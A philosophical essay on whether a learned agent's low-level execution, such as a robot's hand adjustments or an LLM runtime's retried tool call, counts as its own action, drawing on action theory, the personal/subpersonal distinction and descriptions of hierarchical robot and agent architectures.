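# Are a Learned Agent's Low-Level Actions Its Own? Agential Control and the Personal/Subpersonal Distinction

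## Actions, happenings and the question about execution

Philosophers of action ask what separates the things an agent does from the things that merely happen to it or inside it. They have mostly asked this about people, and sometimes animals, but the question now also arises for robots and for software agents built on language models. These systems pursue goals over many steps, and most of their output comes from processes below the level at which they settle on a goal. The question about execution is whether that output is something the agent does, and does rationally, or something that goes on inside it.

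Two invented cases illustrate the question. In the mug case, a person asks a household robot to bring a mug from the kitchen counter. Halfway through the reach, the camera shows that the handle points the wrong way, and the robot's hand turns and opens wider. The wider hand catches a glass beside the mug and knocks it over. In the refund case, a software agent reads a customer's complaint, concludes that the customer should get a refund, and writes a request to a payment service. The payment goes through, but the confirmation comes late. The software around the language model repeats any request that gets no reply, so it sends this one again, and the customer receives the money twice even though the model wrote only one request.

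Both systems are learned agents, meaning that they act on an environment over many steps and that training produced their policy, the rule that maps what an agent observes to what it does next. Low-level execution means the fine-grained outputs that carry out a decision, such as the torque at each joint of an arm, a string of keystrokes, or the steps of a tool call (a request from a language model to another program). The runtime is the engineered software around a language model that turns its text into tool calls, stores memory, and handles retries and stopping. Training shaped the troublesome step in the robot's case, the turn of its hand, whereas an engineer wrote the rule that repeated the payment.

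### One event, many descriptions

In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a person who raises an arm to reach a book is acting, but a person whose arm goes up because somebody else lifts the wrist is not. Both arms go up, and Wittgenstein asked what raising an arm involves beyond the arm's going up.

In *Essays on Actions and Events*, the American philosopher Donald Davidson (2001) used an ordinary morning to look for what separates actions from happenings. He counted getting up, shaving and going downstairs as things he did, and being woken by a violin and stumbling on the edge of a rug as things that happened to him. Grammar is not a reliable test of the difference, since "I contracted malaria" has the same active form as "I danced". Likewise, "the agent paid the customer twice" may be ordinary English and still leave open whether the second payment was something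 the agent did.

For Davidson, an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one true description. He illustrates this with spilt coffee. A man who tips his cup to spill the coffee spills it intentionally. If he tips the cup believing it holds tea, he does not spill the coffee intentionally, but the spilling is still his action, because he intentionally empties the cup, and emptying the cup is the same event as spilling the coffee. If somebody jiggles his hand, we can still say "he spilled the coffee", but the spilling is not his action.

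Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) already gave a central place to the idea that one event can have many descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. She held that actions are intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to them, the sense in which an answer gives a reason for acting. An agent who replies "I was not aware I was doing that" rejects the question. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

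Anscombe's best-known example is a man at a pump. He moves his arm up and down, pumps water, fills a house's cistern and poisons the people who live there, because somebody has contaminated the source and told him so. Meanwhile, muscles contract in his arm and the pump clicks. God and the Good Life's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a teaching text that reprints the passage, applies her test to these descriptions. The man has an answer if asked why he is poisoning the household, but if asked why he is contracting a certain muscle, he will probably reply that he did not realise he was. The contractions are the nearest human equivalent of low-level execution. The test does not count them as something he does intentionally, although "contracting certain muscles" still truly describes the one thing he is doing.

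The glass fits this scheme. If the robot was bringing the mug intentionally, and the sweep of its hand was part of bringing the mug, then the sweep was its action. "Knocking over the glass" also describes that action, but the action was not intentional under that description. Davidson does not count everything that happens while an agent is acting as an action. A man who trips on his way to the dining room was walking intentionally, and his walking caused the trip, so he tripped himself, which is an action, but the tripping is only its consequence. An event with the same consequences as an action need not be one either. A naval officer who presses a button to summon tea, and instead fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, has sunk the ship. If he had fallen against the button because a wave upset his balance, he would not have sunk it in the relevant sense.

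Not everyone accepts this picture. Alvin Goldman preferred to say that an intentional action can generate others, so that turning on a light and thereby alerting a burglar are two actions rather than one. That dispute is about how to count actions, and it matters little here. Maria Alvarez and John Hyman go further in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), holding that some human actions are not intentional under any description and that there are inanimate agents. If they are right, the turn of the robot's hand could be the robot's action even when none of the robot's intentions covers it.

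### Basic action

People do some things by doing others. The man poisons the household by pumping, and he pumps by moving his arm. The chain has to end with something the agent does, but not by doing anything else. Philosophers call this a basic action (Davidson's word is "primitive"). *Action and Aberration* explains that raising an arm is usually basic, because people don't usually raise an arm by doing something else.

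Davidson argues that basic actions are bodily movements, in a sense broad enough to include standing still. When a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear, she has nothing more to do once she has moved her hand. One objection is that to move a finger a man must contract muscles, and to contract muscles he must make certain events occur in his brain, so perhaps those are the basic actions. Davidson accepts the physiology but replies that the man's contracting his muscles is the same action as his moving his finger. It causes the finger to move, but it doesn't cause him to move it. He even intends the contractions under one description, since anyone who raises an arm intends to do with his body whatever is needed to make the arm go up. Davidson is answering Roderick Chisholm, who accepted that a man makes such brain events happen but denied that this is something he does.

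An intention to do "whatever is needed" can cover low-level execution, such as the torque at each joint of the robot's arm as it brought the mug, but it does not by itself make that execution the agent's own action. A woman who tells a builder to do whatever is needed to mend the roof intends the hammer blows under that description, yet the blows are the builder's actions. Davidson's formula avoids this result because it concerns what a man does with his own body, and there is seldom any doubt where a human body ends. There is a great deal of doubt about what counts as the body of a software agent whose requests pass through a runtime, and the formula cannot resolve it.

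It is also unclear what the basic actions of a learned agent would be. One robot's planner might issue "grasp the mug" as a single command, while another's might specify a new hand position many times a second. A language model produces text in fragments of words, and nobody would naturally call producing each fragment an action.

### The standard causal theory

The next question is what makes an event intentional under a description. Davidson proposed that a reason explains an action by causing it. The reason consists of a favourable attitude toward actions of some kind, usually a desire, and a belief that this action is of that kind. He argued from the fact that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates this with Larry, who goes to the barber wanting both a haircut and a bottle of cream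 soda, which the barber also sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip. Davidson holds that if Larry went for the haircut, it must be because his desire for a haircut, and not his desire for soda, caused him to go.

Later philosophers, above all Michael Bratman, added intentions as distinct mental states. A person may want clean teeth and believe that seeing a dentist is the way to get them, yet not go until she intends to. The resulting standard causal theory holds that behaviour is an intentional action when an intention, or a belief and a desire, causes it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" is meant to exclude deviant causation, as when a climber's wish to be rid of his partner unnerves him so much that he loses his grip on the rope. Anscombe's followers reject the causal theory and explain intentional action through the agent's practical knowledge of what he is doing.

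The theory requires mental states, and it is unclear whether a learned agent has any. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) states that AI systems are not known to have mental states as philosophers have historically discussed them, which suggests they lack the fundamental characteristics of genuine agency. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) is more permissive, treating a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, much depends on whether ascribing a belief requires the right internal representation or only successful prediction of behaviour. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes part of the difficulty to philosophers taking human intentional action as the paradigm, which makes it hard for them to give a positive account of anything simpler.

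Resolving that doubt in the robot's favour would still leave the question about execution open. The theory requires a cause of the right sort and a movement, but the question is about what happens between them. In the mug case, this is after the robot has set out and before it has the mug, when its hand turns and opens.

### Four questions about one movement

Someone who asks whether a piece of execution "really belongs to" an agent may be asking any of these questions:

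- Is it an action at all, or a mere happening?
- Is it this agent's action, or somebody else's?
- Is it intentional, and under which description?
- Is it rational, in the sense that the agent does it for a reason and the reason is a decent one?

Writing about AI often doesn't distinguish them. *Active Inference* (2026) defines agency as the capacity for actions that are at once intentional, rational and explainable. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), a taxonomy of what AI agents do, classifies executing a plan, reflecting on a failure and updating a to-do list all as actions. These choices may suit those works' purposes, but the mug case shows why they are inadequate for execution.

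If a faulty motor jerks the robot's arm into the glass, the movement is not an action, and the remaining questions don't arise. A reflex needs only its stimulus, but some stimulus-driven actions, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, occur only when the agent is already in a particular intentional state. Similarly, the robot's hand turns in mid-reach to suit a mug handle only while the robot is fetching a mug. This supports calling the turn an action, but doesn't prove that it is one.

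Suppose instead that a remote operator takes over for the last few centimetres and turns the hand with a joystick. The joints move just as before, but the operator performs the action. Many real arrangements fall between the robot working alone and the operator steering every joint. *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition* (2026) describes a human who selects a location for inspection and a drone that works out and executes the movements needed to get there. It treats control in such cases as distributed across agents. This is a sensible description of the engineering, but it leaves open whose action each movement is.

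If we set the operator aside, knocking over the glass is plausibly the robot's action, but it is plainly not intentional. The robot may turn its hand intentionally, as part of bringing the mug, without intentionally rotating it by a specific number of degrees.

Rationality is a separate matter from all of this. People act intentionally against their own better judgement. Davidson remarks that such a person has a reason for what he does, but none for letting it defeat the better reason against doing it. A robot that reached straight across the glass when its own map showed a clear path on the other side would likewise be acting intentionally but stupidly. A process can also suit the goal without being rational. If the robot has soft rubber fingertips, they mould to the handle and improve the grip, but nobody supposes that the rubber, or the robot because of the rubber, has acted for a reason.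 The hard part is explaining why the learned adjustment of the hand should be judged differently from the squashing of the fingertips, if it should.

### Two simple answers

Calling everything a learned agent outputs its action would avoid the sorting, but it would erase the distinction between actions and happenings for machines. Engineers commonly call whatever the policy emits at a given step "the action", which is harmless as long as the usage stays technical. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) acknowledges that the conditions for agency in AI research are much looser than those for human beings. *Transforming Agency* (2024), a study of large language models, argues that no system's output automatically qualifies as an action. It contrasts intentionally reaching for a bicycle, which is an action, with being pushed towards it by the wind, which is an event. If every output were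 an action, the jerk from the faulty motor would count as one just as the reach does, since both are outputs of the robot. Calling every output an action also doesn't help with the double refund, because whether the second request was the agent's output depends on whether the runtime is part of the agent.

The opposite answer is that only the decisions are the agent's actions. The robot decides to bring the mug, and everything after that is subpersonal, belonging to the parts and processes inside the agent. In support of this view, goals and reasons are easiest to find at the decision, and no one deliberates about joint torques. But it implies that the robot never brings anybody a mug, and by the same reasoning that people never do either; they only decide to. Davidson calls a closely related view, that all anyone ever does is will things to happen, a "bad old doctrine". Anscombe argues that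 it is a mistake to locate the real intention in something that initiates the movements. The view also fits poorly with research on human motor control, which increasingly treats decision-making as continuing after a movement has begun and until it is complete.

The answer has a further difficulty for learned agents, because the robot's decision to fetch the mug is also an output of trained machinery. If that origin alone rules out the turn of the hand as the robot's own doing, it also rules out the decision, and then the robot does nothing at all.

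## How learned agents divide decision from execution

Learned agents differ in how much processing lies between choosing a goal and moving a joint or sending a request, and in how much of that processing was learned. One robot may use a single trained network to turn sensor readings into joint positions, while another may stack several networks, each running faster than the one above it. In most software agents, the layer below the trained model is hand-written code.

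### A single policy

The simplest design does not separate decision from execution. Many times a second, the policy receives an observation and outputs a motor command. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards, models this as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step the agent observes the state *s* of its environment and picks an action *a*, and one step later the environment returns a reward and a new state. The policy π gives the probability π(*s*, *a*) of picking action *a* in state *s*. Training adjusts π to maximize the expected total of future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less.

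A 2026 project at Carnegie Mellon University used this design to get a humanoid robot to open doors that have a crash bar. The team trained one policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. It takes in readings of the robot's own body and processed sensor data about the door, and it puts out desired positions for 29 joints. A PD (proportional-derivative) controller, which is a short formula and involves no learning, then works out how hard each motor should push:

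torque = *k*₁ × (desired angle − actual angle) − *k*₂ × joint speed

Engineers choose the two constants. So even a policy that goes "straight to motor commands" usually stops one small step above the motors.

This policy's designers expressed the goal of opening the door in the reward, not in an instruction that the policy takes as input. The policy does the one thing that training rewarded. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is more flexible because it takes a verbal instruction as well as camera images, and can pursue a different goal when the words change. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EmbodiedSkills* that such end-to-end policies typically leave intermediate decisions implicit. When a task fails, it can be hard to tell whether the robot misidentified the object, pursued the wrong subgoal or moved badly. If the robot in the mug case worked this way, its records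 would contain joint targets that at some point begin to rotate the wrist, but no entry for a decision to rotate it.

### Options: policies that call other policies

A single policy of this kind has no means of representing a course of action that lasts for a while. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set out to add one. Their example is a traveller who decides to visit a distant city, then whether to fly or drive, then to call a taxi, and so on down to the muscle contractions that lift the telephone receiver. They introduced the option, a learned or hand-built subroutine with three parts:

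- an initiation set *I*, the states in which the option can start;
- an inner policy π, which picks the individual actions while the option is running;
- a termination condition β, where β(*s*) is the probability that the option stops on reaching state *s*.

An open-the-door option might start only where there is a door. Its inner policy, π, would have the robot reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination condition, β, would end the option once the door was open. After each action, the robot stops with the probability β assigns to the new state, and otherwise takes another action from π. If β were 0.1 everywhere, the option would last ten steps on average.

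A higher-level policy μ picks an option, waits for it to stop, and then picks another, so its decisions come at irregular intervals, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) notes. But if somebody takes the mug away in mid-reach, there is no point in finishing the reach. Sutton and colleagues therefore also let the system interrupt an option. At each step, it compares the expected rewards of continuing and of choosing again, and it drops the option if continuing is worth less. If the mug's handle merely points the wrong way, the system need not interrupt the reach, because a good inner policy can turn the hand by itself.

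Two features of the formalism make it hard to use for separating decision from execution. First, a single action counts as an option that stops after exactly one step, and options can select other options. Choosing a joint torque and choosing to go to lunch are therefore formally the same kind of choice, and differ in how long they last. Second, every policy over options determines a "flat" policy that picks the same individual actions with the same probabilities. The flat policy usually has to take past events into account, because the right action depends on which option is running. A robot with its hand on a doorknob should turn the knob if it is opening the door, and rub it if it is polishing the knob. Still, someone with only a recording of the robot's movements could not generally tell whether a hierarchy had produced them.

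Designers vary in how much of an option they leave to training. The 1999 paper allows for handmade options, such as a routine for docking with a battery charger that works only when the charger is in sight. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) follows a common later practice of letting every option start anywhere and learning only the inner policy and the stopping rule. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), options remain the most widely used formalism for extended actions, though some systems replace the learned stopping probability with a fixed rule, a threshold or a triggering event.

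Humanoid robots now often have a similar division. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes LeVERB, a system in which a vision-language policy outputs "verbs" as numerical codes. A whole-body controller, trained separately by reinforcement learning, turns each verb into movement.

### A slow planner above a fast policy

Large vision-language models can interpret a kitchen scene and a spoken request, but they are too slow to control a robot's hand. Policies fast enough to do so have tended to be narrow. The robot maker Figure gave this trade-off as its reason for building *Helix* from a slow system and a fast one, and many robots now have such a split.

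In the system Wang and colleagues describe, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL takes the instruction and camera images and writes an ordered list of subgoals in words. The runtime then checks that the next proposed step makes sense in the current state, for instance that the latest image isn't out of date. If the step passes, a VLA policy named π0.5 receives the current subgoal, the image and the robot's state, and outputs a chunk, a short sequence of movement commands with a maximum length. The runtime rejects a chunk that is too long, in the wrong format or meant for an earlier subgoal. After the robot executes the chunk, a verifier examines a new image and chooses whether to go on to the next subgoal, try another chunk, look again, replan, recover from a failure or finish.

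The planner, the movement policy and the verifier are each trained separately, and the checks are code. For the movement policy, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of π0.5 on each of 50 simulated tasks, using demonstrations of single subtasks. They trained Qwen3-VL on records of earlier decisions to schedule the steps, and kept the movement policy frozen during that training.

They then removed parts of the loop to see how much each contributed, running 100 attempts at each of the 50 tasks:

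| Version of the loop | Average success | Success at hanging up a mug |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.2% | 38% |
| No checking between chunks | 48.2% | 6% |
| Whole instruction in place of subgoals | 34.4% | 12% |
| One 32-step chunk per subgoal, no retries | 19.5% | 2% |

The fall from 86.2% to 48.2% is the most informative result. The movement policy, the subgoals and the total number of chunks stayed the same, so the loss came from no longer checking progress and adapting to it. Much of the robots' success therefore depended on these adjustments during the task, rather than on the original plan or any one movement. The other two results are harder to interpret. The policy had learned from demonstrations of single subtasks, so a whole-task instruction was unfamiliar input, and a robot with one chunk per subgoal may use up that chunk before reaching the subgoal.

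Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, from January 2026, describes a commercial humanoid with three layers of control. System 2 interprets the scene and the request and produces goals, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. It passes these goals down as latents, strings of numbers that the next network has learned to use, rather than as sentences. System 1 combines the latents with images from cameras in the head and palms, touch readings from the fingertips and the positions of the joints, and outputs target positions for every joint in the body 200 times a second. System 0 tracks those targets while keeping the robot balanced, and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. Figure trained System 0, a fairly small network, on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data and in simulation, and says that it replaces 109,504 lines of handwritten code. The company gives no rate for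 System 2 in this robot, but in the original Helix it ran at about 7–9 Hz, according to the model directory Curiosity. Figure has since published results for a newer version, Helix 2.5, which completed 56% of trials in homes it had not trained in, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*.

The top layer can run far more slowly than the bottom one. In *HANDOFF* (2026), the top layer splits an instruction into simple tasks about once every 17 minutes. A vision-language model locates objects every ten seconds, a skill selector sets targets for the body and wrists at 1 to 50 Hz, a learned controller runs at 50 Hz, and the joints follow at 500 Hz. The top layer mostly matches patterns in the text of the instruction and calls a language model only when no pattern fits, even though it sounds most like the layer that makes the decisions.

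A policy can issue many commands a second without correcting its course often. The movement policy in *WEVO* (2026) issues targets at 20 Hz, but it produces 40 of them at a time, so it gets a new image only every two seconds. *CLIFT* (2026) runs a Google DeepMind model on a humanoid in chunks of 1.6 seconds, and the model replans only when a chunk is over. Meanwhile, a learned controller keeps the robot balanced and its joints on target. If the mug slid sideways just after a chunk began, the robot would keep reaching, accurately and with good balance, for where the mug had been.

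The lower layers often work the same way wherever their targets come from. In *OpenHLM* (2026), either a trained model or a human operator sends whole-body commands at about 10 Hz, and the same controller turns them into joint positions at about 50 Hz. *EgoX* (2026) sends targets at 30 Hz to several different robots, whose controllers run at 50 to 400 Hz. What the upper layer must specify depends on the task. According to *Physical AI* (2026), the upper layer can often direct the arms and leave the legs to a local controller, but not when a foot has to move an object. Helix 02 lifts a dishwasher door with its foot when its hands are full, so its upper layers must direct the legs for more than balance.

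### A language model and its runtime

Software agents have a similar split between specifying an action and carrying it out. Some robots even use the same format. The planner in *HoloAgent-0* (2026) issues skill calls that specify what the robot should achieve, and the software for each body determines how. But physical skills can partly succeed, and feedback on them may arrive late or incomplete. Software tools more often return a definite result, although in the refund case the confirmation came late.

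A typical agent of this type works in a loop. In *CutVerse* (2026), a test of agents that edit video on a desktop computer, the model receives a screenshot, the task and in some cases a history of recent steps. It writes structured text specifying one action, such as a click at certain coordinates, a keystroke or a drag. A separate program parses the text and carries out the action, and the model gets a new screenshot. The loop has no fixed rate, because each cycle lasts as long as the model takes to write and the tool takes to respond. The model can end the task itself by choosing the action "Terminate". Other systems also set limits from outside. The main agent in *Cutscene Agent* (2026), which makes animated scenes for games, hands work to sub-agents that each have a list of permitted tools and a maximum number of turns.

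*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general account of such systems, dividing them into a learned core and an engineered runtime. It calls the boundary between them the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division of mind from body, but the name refers only to a way of building software and implies nothing about minds.

The learned core is a language model. It first learned to predict text and other records of human activity, and its developers have usually trained it further. It produces symbols: reasoning, plans, the name of a tool, and the details to send to that tool. The runtime does the rest, which includes assembling the prompt, retrieving documents, storing memory, determining which tools exist and which the model may use, limiting how often it can use them, and handling retries and stopping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this software the harness,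 another common name for it.

Only text or structured data that the runtime can parse passes between the model and the runtime. The model sends words and tool calls, and it receives only what the runtime writes into the prompt. In the refund case, the retry rule and the second request are both on the runtime's side. Unless the runtime mentions the retry in the next prompt, even a highly capable model has no information about it and might tell the customer that a single refund is on its way.

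The same model can therefore behave quite differently in different runtimes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that seemingly superficial changes, such as reformatting the prompt or stored memories, can substantially alter what an agent does.

Brains have layers too. Circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem stabilise posture, breathing and walking. Loops through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select among competing actions, and the cerebellum corrects for errors and delays. The cortex adds flexible prediction and planning, which bias the older circuits without replacing them. Neurons in the spinal cord can control muscles without information about where the animal is going or why. In this respect, they resemble the code that sends a payment in a software agent, which has no access to the customer's complaint.

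Brains and language-model agents differ in how their layers connect and in whether control or prediction came first. In a brain, each layer keeps its own changing state, learns in its own way and continuously exchanges dense signals with the others. Errors in a movement, or a change in arousal, affect the choice of the next action without first being put into words. In a language-model agent, anything carried from one step to the next must be text in the prompt or in stored memory, and a human designer had to foresee which variables would matter. Brains evolved to control behaviour, and prediction developed because it helped with that, whereas language models learned to predict first and engineers added control afterwards.

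That second contrast is about training, but whether a system has a Cartesian cut doesn't depend on how it was trained. A model that learned entirely by trial and error would still be on one side of a cut if outside code contained its stopping rules, permissions and memory format. Robots can have a cut too. In EmbodiedSkills, the checks between the planner and the movement policy are outside code of this kind. The layers of Helix 02, however, are all trained and pass numerical signals downward, which is somewhat closer to the arrangement in brains.

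The division between decision and execution is also weakening in software agents. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning to train models on long sequences of tool calls, and the models learn which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors. A refund agent trained this way might send a second request when the first got no answer. The customer would be paid twice, as before, but the repeated request would come from the learned model rather than an engineer's rule.

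### Where each design settles what happens

People usually set the overall goal, whatever the system's design. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that current AI systems mostly receive their end goals from their human operators and are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. The designs differ more in which part of the system settles the plan, makes corrections and decides when to stop.

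| Design | Goal | Plan | Correction | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | In the reward during training, or in an instruction the policy receives | No separate step; implicit in the policy | In the policy, at each new observation; the motor controller corrects joint errors | Usually outside the policy: the task ends, time runs out or a person steps in |
| Policy over options | In the reward; an option may also have its own subgoal | In the higher-level policy, as it selects options | In the running option's inner policy, at each step; in the higher-level policy if it can interrupt | In each option's termination condition; the whole task ends as for a single policy |
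| Slow planner above a fast policy | In a person's instruction | In the vision-language model, as subgoals in words (EmbodiedSkills) or latents (Helix 02) | In the movement policy, at each new chunk or target; in the controller below it; in EmbodiedSkills, also in the verifier between chunks | In EmbodiedSkills, the verifier ends a subgoal, and the high-level model ends the task unless it reaches the runtime's step limit |
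| Language model and runtime | In a user's request, which the runtime puts into the prompt | In the model, as text | In the model, when results come back in the prompt; in the runtime, for automatic retries | In the runtime's rules and limits; in the model too, if it can issue a command to stop |

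## The personal level and the subpersonal level

Someone who knows a robot's design can usually identify the component that turned its hand, whether that was a single trained policy or a fast controller below a slow planner. It can then seem that the component turned the hand, leaving nothing for the robot as a whole to do. The same thought arises about people, since nerves and muscles are at work whenever a person moves. Philosophers who discuss it usually start from the distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels, which Daniel Dennett introduced in *Content and Consciousness* (1969).

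### Where explanations of a person stop

Dennett's example was pain. If a woman touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away, we can explain this by saying that it hurt. We can add little about how she knew which hand hurt, because she didn't work it out from anything. According to Dennett, once we have said that a person is in pain, that she knows which part of her hurts, and that this made her react, we have said all we can in the vocabulary for persons. We can go on to study the nerves between her fingers and her spine, which carry signals but are not in pain. When we do, we leave "the explanatory level of people and their sensations and activities" for "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system".

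Hornsby (2000), in *Personal and Sub-Personal*, defends this early version of the distinction, which she thinks Dennett later abandoned. She traces it to Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that philosophers mistake certain questions about persons for questions about internal machinery. Explanations by reasons also stop early. A passenger gets on a bus because she wants to go to Westminster and thinks the bus goes there. If someone asks how she moves her leg to step aboard, Hornsby's answer is that the passenger just can. A physiologist could explain at length how her nervous system gives her this ability, but that would answer a different question.

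De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble (2007), in *Beyond persons*, illustrate Ryle's view with John, who drives to the supermarket because he wants milk. If he gets there, his reasons explain the trip, and we need not look for hidden causes. If he has a mild stroke on the way and crashes, we have to look inside him to explain the crash. Similarly, the robot's task explains why it reached for the mug, while a faulty motor would explain why its arm jerked. Subpersonal explanation also applies when nothing goes wrong, because we have to look at the parts of John and the robot to explain how he has the coordination to drive and how the robot's hand turned in time.

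### What the distinction divides

Dennett used the terms "personal" and "subpersonal" for levels of explanation, but later writers have also used them to sort states, processes and parts of the body. An argument that is sound on one of these readings can fail on another.

Hornsby and John McDowell take the distinction to separate two kinds of explanation. A personal-level explanation makes what someone did intelligible by showing that it was reasonable, given what she wanted and believed. A subpersonal explanation shows how one event led to another, and nothing in it is reasonable or unreasonable. In McDowell's terms, facts about the nervous system enable a person to see or act, but they do not constitute her seeing or acting. Hornsby contrasts persons with gases, whose behaviour physicists can explain again at a lower level by the motion of molecules. She denies that anyone could do this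 for a person who acts for a reason, because a description of neurons alone doesn't mention anybody who has reasons.

Hornsby's argument concerns what happens between a decision and the resulting movement. Suppose that a part of the brain moves a person's hand. It can't do so directly, because moving something at a distance would be psychokinesis. An agent who moves one thing by moving another has to know how the second depends on the first, and parts of the brain don't have such knowledge. So it must be the person who moves the hand. A critic can reply that a part of the brain causes the hand to move without "moving" it in the sense in which agents move things. Hornsby expects this reply but thinks it doesn't defeat her argument, because an account that mentions only such causes contains no agent.

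Hornsby discusses only persons, but a similar point applies to robots. In EmbodiedSkills, neither the planner nor the movement policy carries out the whole task, so if anything in the system fetches the mug, it is the whole robot.

Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, also applies the distinction to explanations, but draws it differently. A horizontal explanation cites earlier events, such as the stone that hit a window and broke it. A vertical explanation cites a thing's parts or structure, such as the molecular structure that made the glass shatter the way it did. Everyday explanations that cite beliefs and desires are horizontal, and subpersonal explanations are vertical. Psychologists split a capacity such as seeing depth into simpler capacities, assign each to a subsystem, and split those again, until the remaining capacities are simple enough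 to explain by mechanical or biological laws. They describe the subsystems in psychological terms, for instance as evaluating information. Critics object that this explains one intelligent agent by putting smaller ones inside it, but the regress ends if the smaller agents are less intelligent at each step.

Drayson treats subpersonal explanation as a kind of psychology. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, a survey of the debate, she adds that Hornsby, McDowell and their allies use the term for explanations that are not psychological, such as physiological ones. This description doesn't fully fit Hornsby, who accepts a "sub-personal psychology" that treats subsystems as if they had beliefs, provided that nobody takes the attribution of beliefs literally.

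Many writers speak instead of personal and subpersonal states or processes. According to Drayson's survey, they usually have in mind a distinction that Stephen Stich drew in 1978. Some of the states that psychologists posit correspond to beliefs, which a person can report and use in reasoning. Stich called the rest subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. Examples are a child's stored rules of grammar and the stages by which the visual system turns light intensities into edges. Jerry Fodor later used "sub-personal" for operations of this sort, and wrote that they correspond to nothing that people, as opposed to their nervous systems, "ever do". Uriah Kriegel calls the dorsal stream subpersonal. This visual pathway in the brain guides fine movements of the hand without conscious control, and is probably the closest human counterpart to whatever turned the robot's hand.

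Drayson objects that two kinds of explanation do not imply two kinds of state. If a belief is a computational state of the brain, then an explanation that cites the belief and one that cites the computation refer to the same thing. She also shows how using "subpersonal" in two senses can undermine an argument. José Luis Bermúdez describes Fodor's theory of thinking as a theory of subpersonal states, adds that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious self-criticism, and concludes that the theory cannot account for self-criticism. But in the first step "subpersonal" covers every state the theory posits, and in the second it covers only the subdoxastic ones.

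On the simplest reading, the distinction separates wholes from parts. Drayson, in *Personal/subpersonal distinction*, contrasts a person who recognises a painting with the fusiform gyrus, a brain region that cognitive scientists say recognises faces. Drayson regards this reading as faithful to Dennett. Hornsby thinks it leaves out what matters, because a gas and its molecules are also a whole and its parts, yet nobody explains the behaviour of either in terms of reasons.

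Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, avoids some of these disputes by arguing that the distinction applies primarily to descriptive statements, and to explanations only because they consist of statements. "The robot turned its hand towards the handle" is about the whole robot, and "the wrist controller raised its output" is about a part. Both can be true of the same movement, just as Anscombe's man at the pump both pumps water and contracts his muscles. This reading is the most useful for questions about execution because it doesn't assume that a movement must belong to one level or the other.

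### Four distinctions that come apart from it

Personal-level explanations can cite unconscious states, though people often treat the personal level as the conscious one. For example, a Freudian analyst might explain why a man keeps forgetting his brother's birthday by citing a resentment he isn't aware of. This explanation is still about the man and his feelings, not about one of his parts. Drayson cites psychoanalysis to make this point.

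Both controlled and automatic behaviour can belong to the personal level. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, discusses people who say they prefer healthy snacks but, in a fast sorting task, find it easier to group sugary snacks with pleasant things. He cites a 2005 study by Marco Perugini as evidence that such people are more likely to pick a sugary snack when they have the choice. The preference operates automatically, but taking the snack is something a person does, and "she likes sweet things" is an ordinary explanation of it.

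A description can be abstract without being about a whole person. Thomas Griffiths and colleagues model parts of human thinking, such as language processing, as testing hypotheses that each assign probabilities to possible data. Their models initially leave out the mechanism. Yet, as Rupert points out, nobody consciously entertains these hypotheses, and there is no reason to think that the whole person, rather than some component, tests them. Similarly, "System 2 passes a goal to System 1" is an abstract description of the parts of Figure's robot.

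Finally, the personal/subpersonal distinction can be confused with the three levels of the vision scientist David Marr. Marr separated what a system computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. In early vision, the task is to find edges, the procedure is to look for a mathematical sign of sudden changes in light intensity, and the machinery consists of cells in and just behind the retina. All three descriptions are subpersonal, since a person looking at a mug sees it without searching for changes in light intensity. De Pinedo-Garcia and Noble complain that Marr himself tended to shift from describing the contents of such computations to describing what the whole organism perceives.

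### Doubts about the line

In a 2000 paper subtitled "a difference without a distinction", Bermúdez rejects a principled line between personal and subpersonal explanation, and he allows subpersonal states among the causes that explain what a person does. Reaction times, which he counts as personal-level behaviour, show why the line is hard to draw. A driver's reason for braking is that a child has run into the road, but explaining why she took 0.7 seconds rather than 0.5 requires facts about how her visual and motor systems work. Similarly, the position of the handle explains why the robot's hand turned, but explaining why it opened wide enough to hit the glass may require details of the trained network.

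One reply is that an explanation can contain both personal and subpersonal statements. If the distinction applies to statements, as Dänzer argues, a mixed explanation of the driver's braking doesn't undermine it, just as a sentence that mixes French and English doesn't undermine the distinction between the two languages. However, Hornsby wanted the personal level to be self-contained, and mixed explanations suggest that it often isn't.

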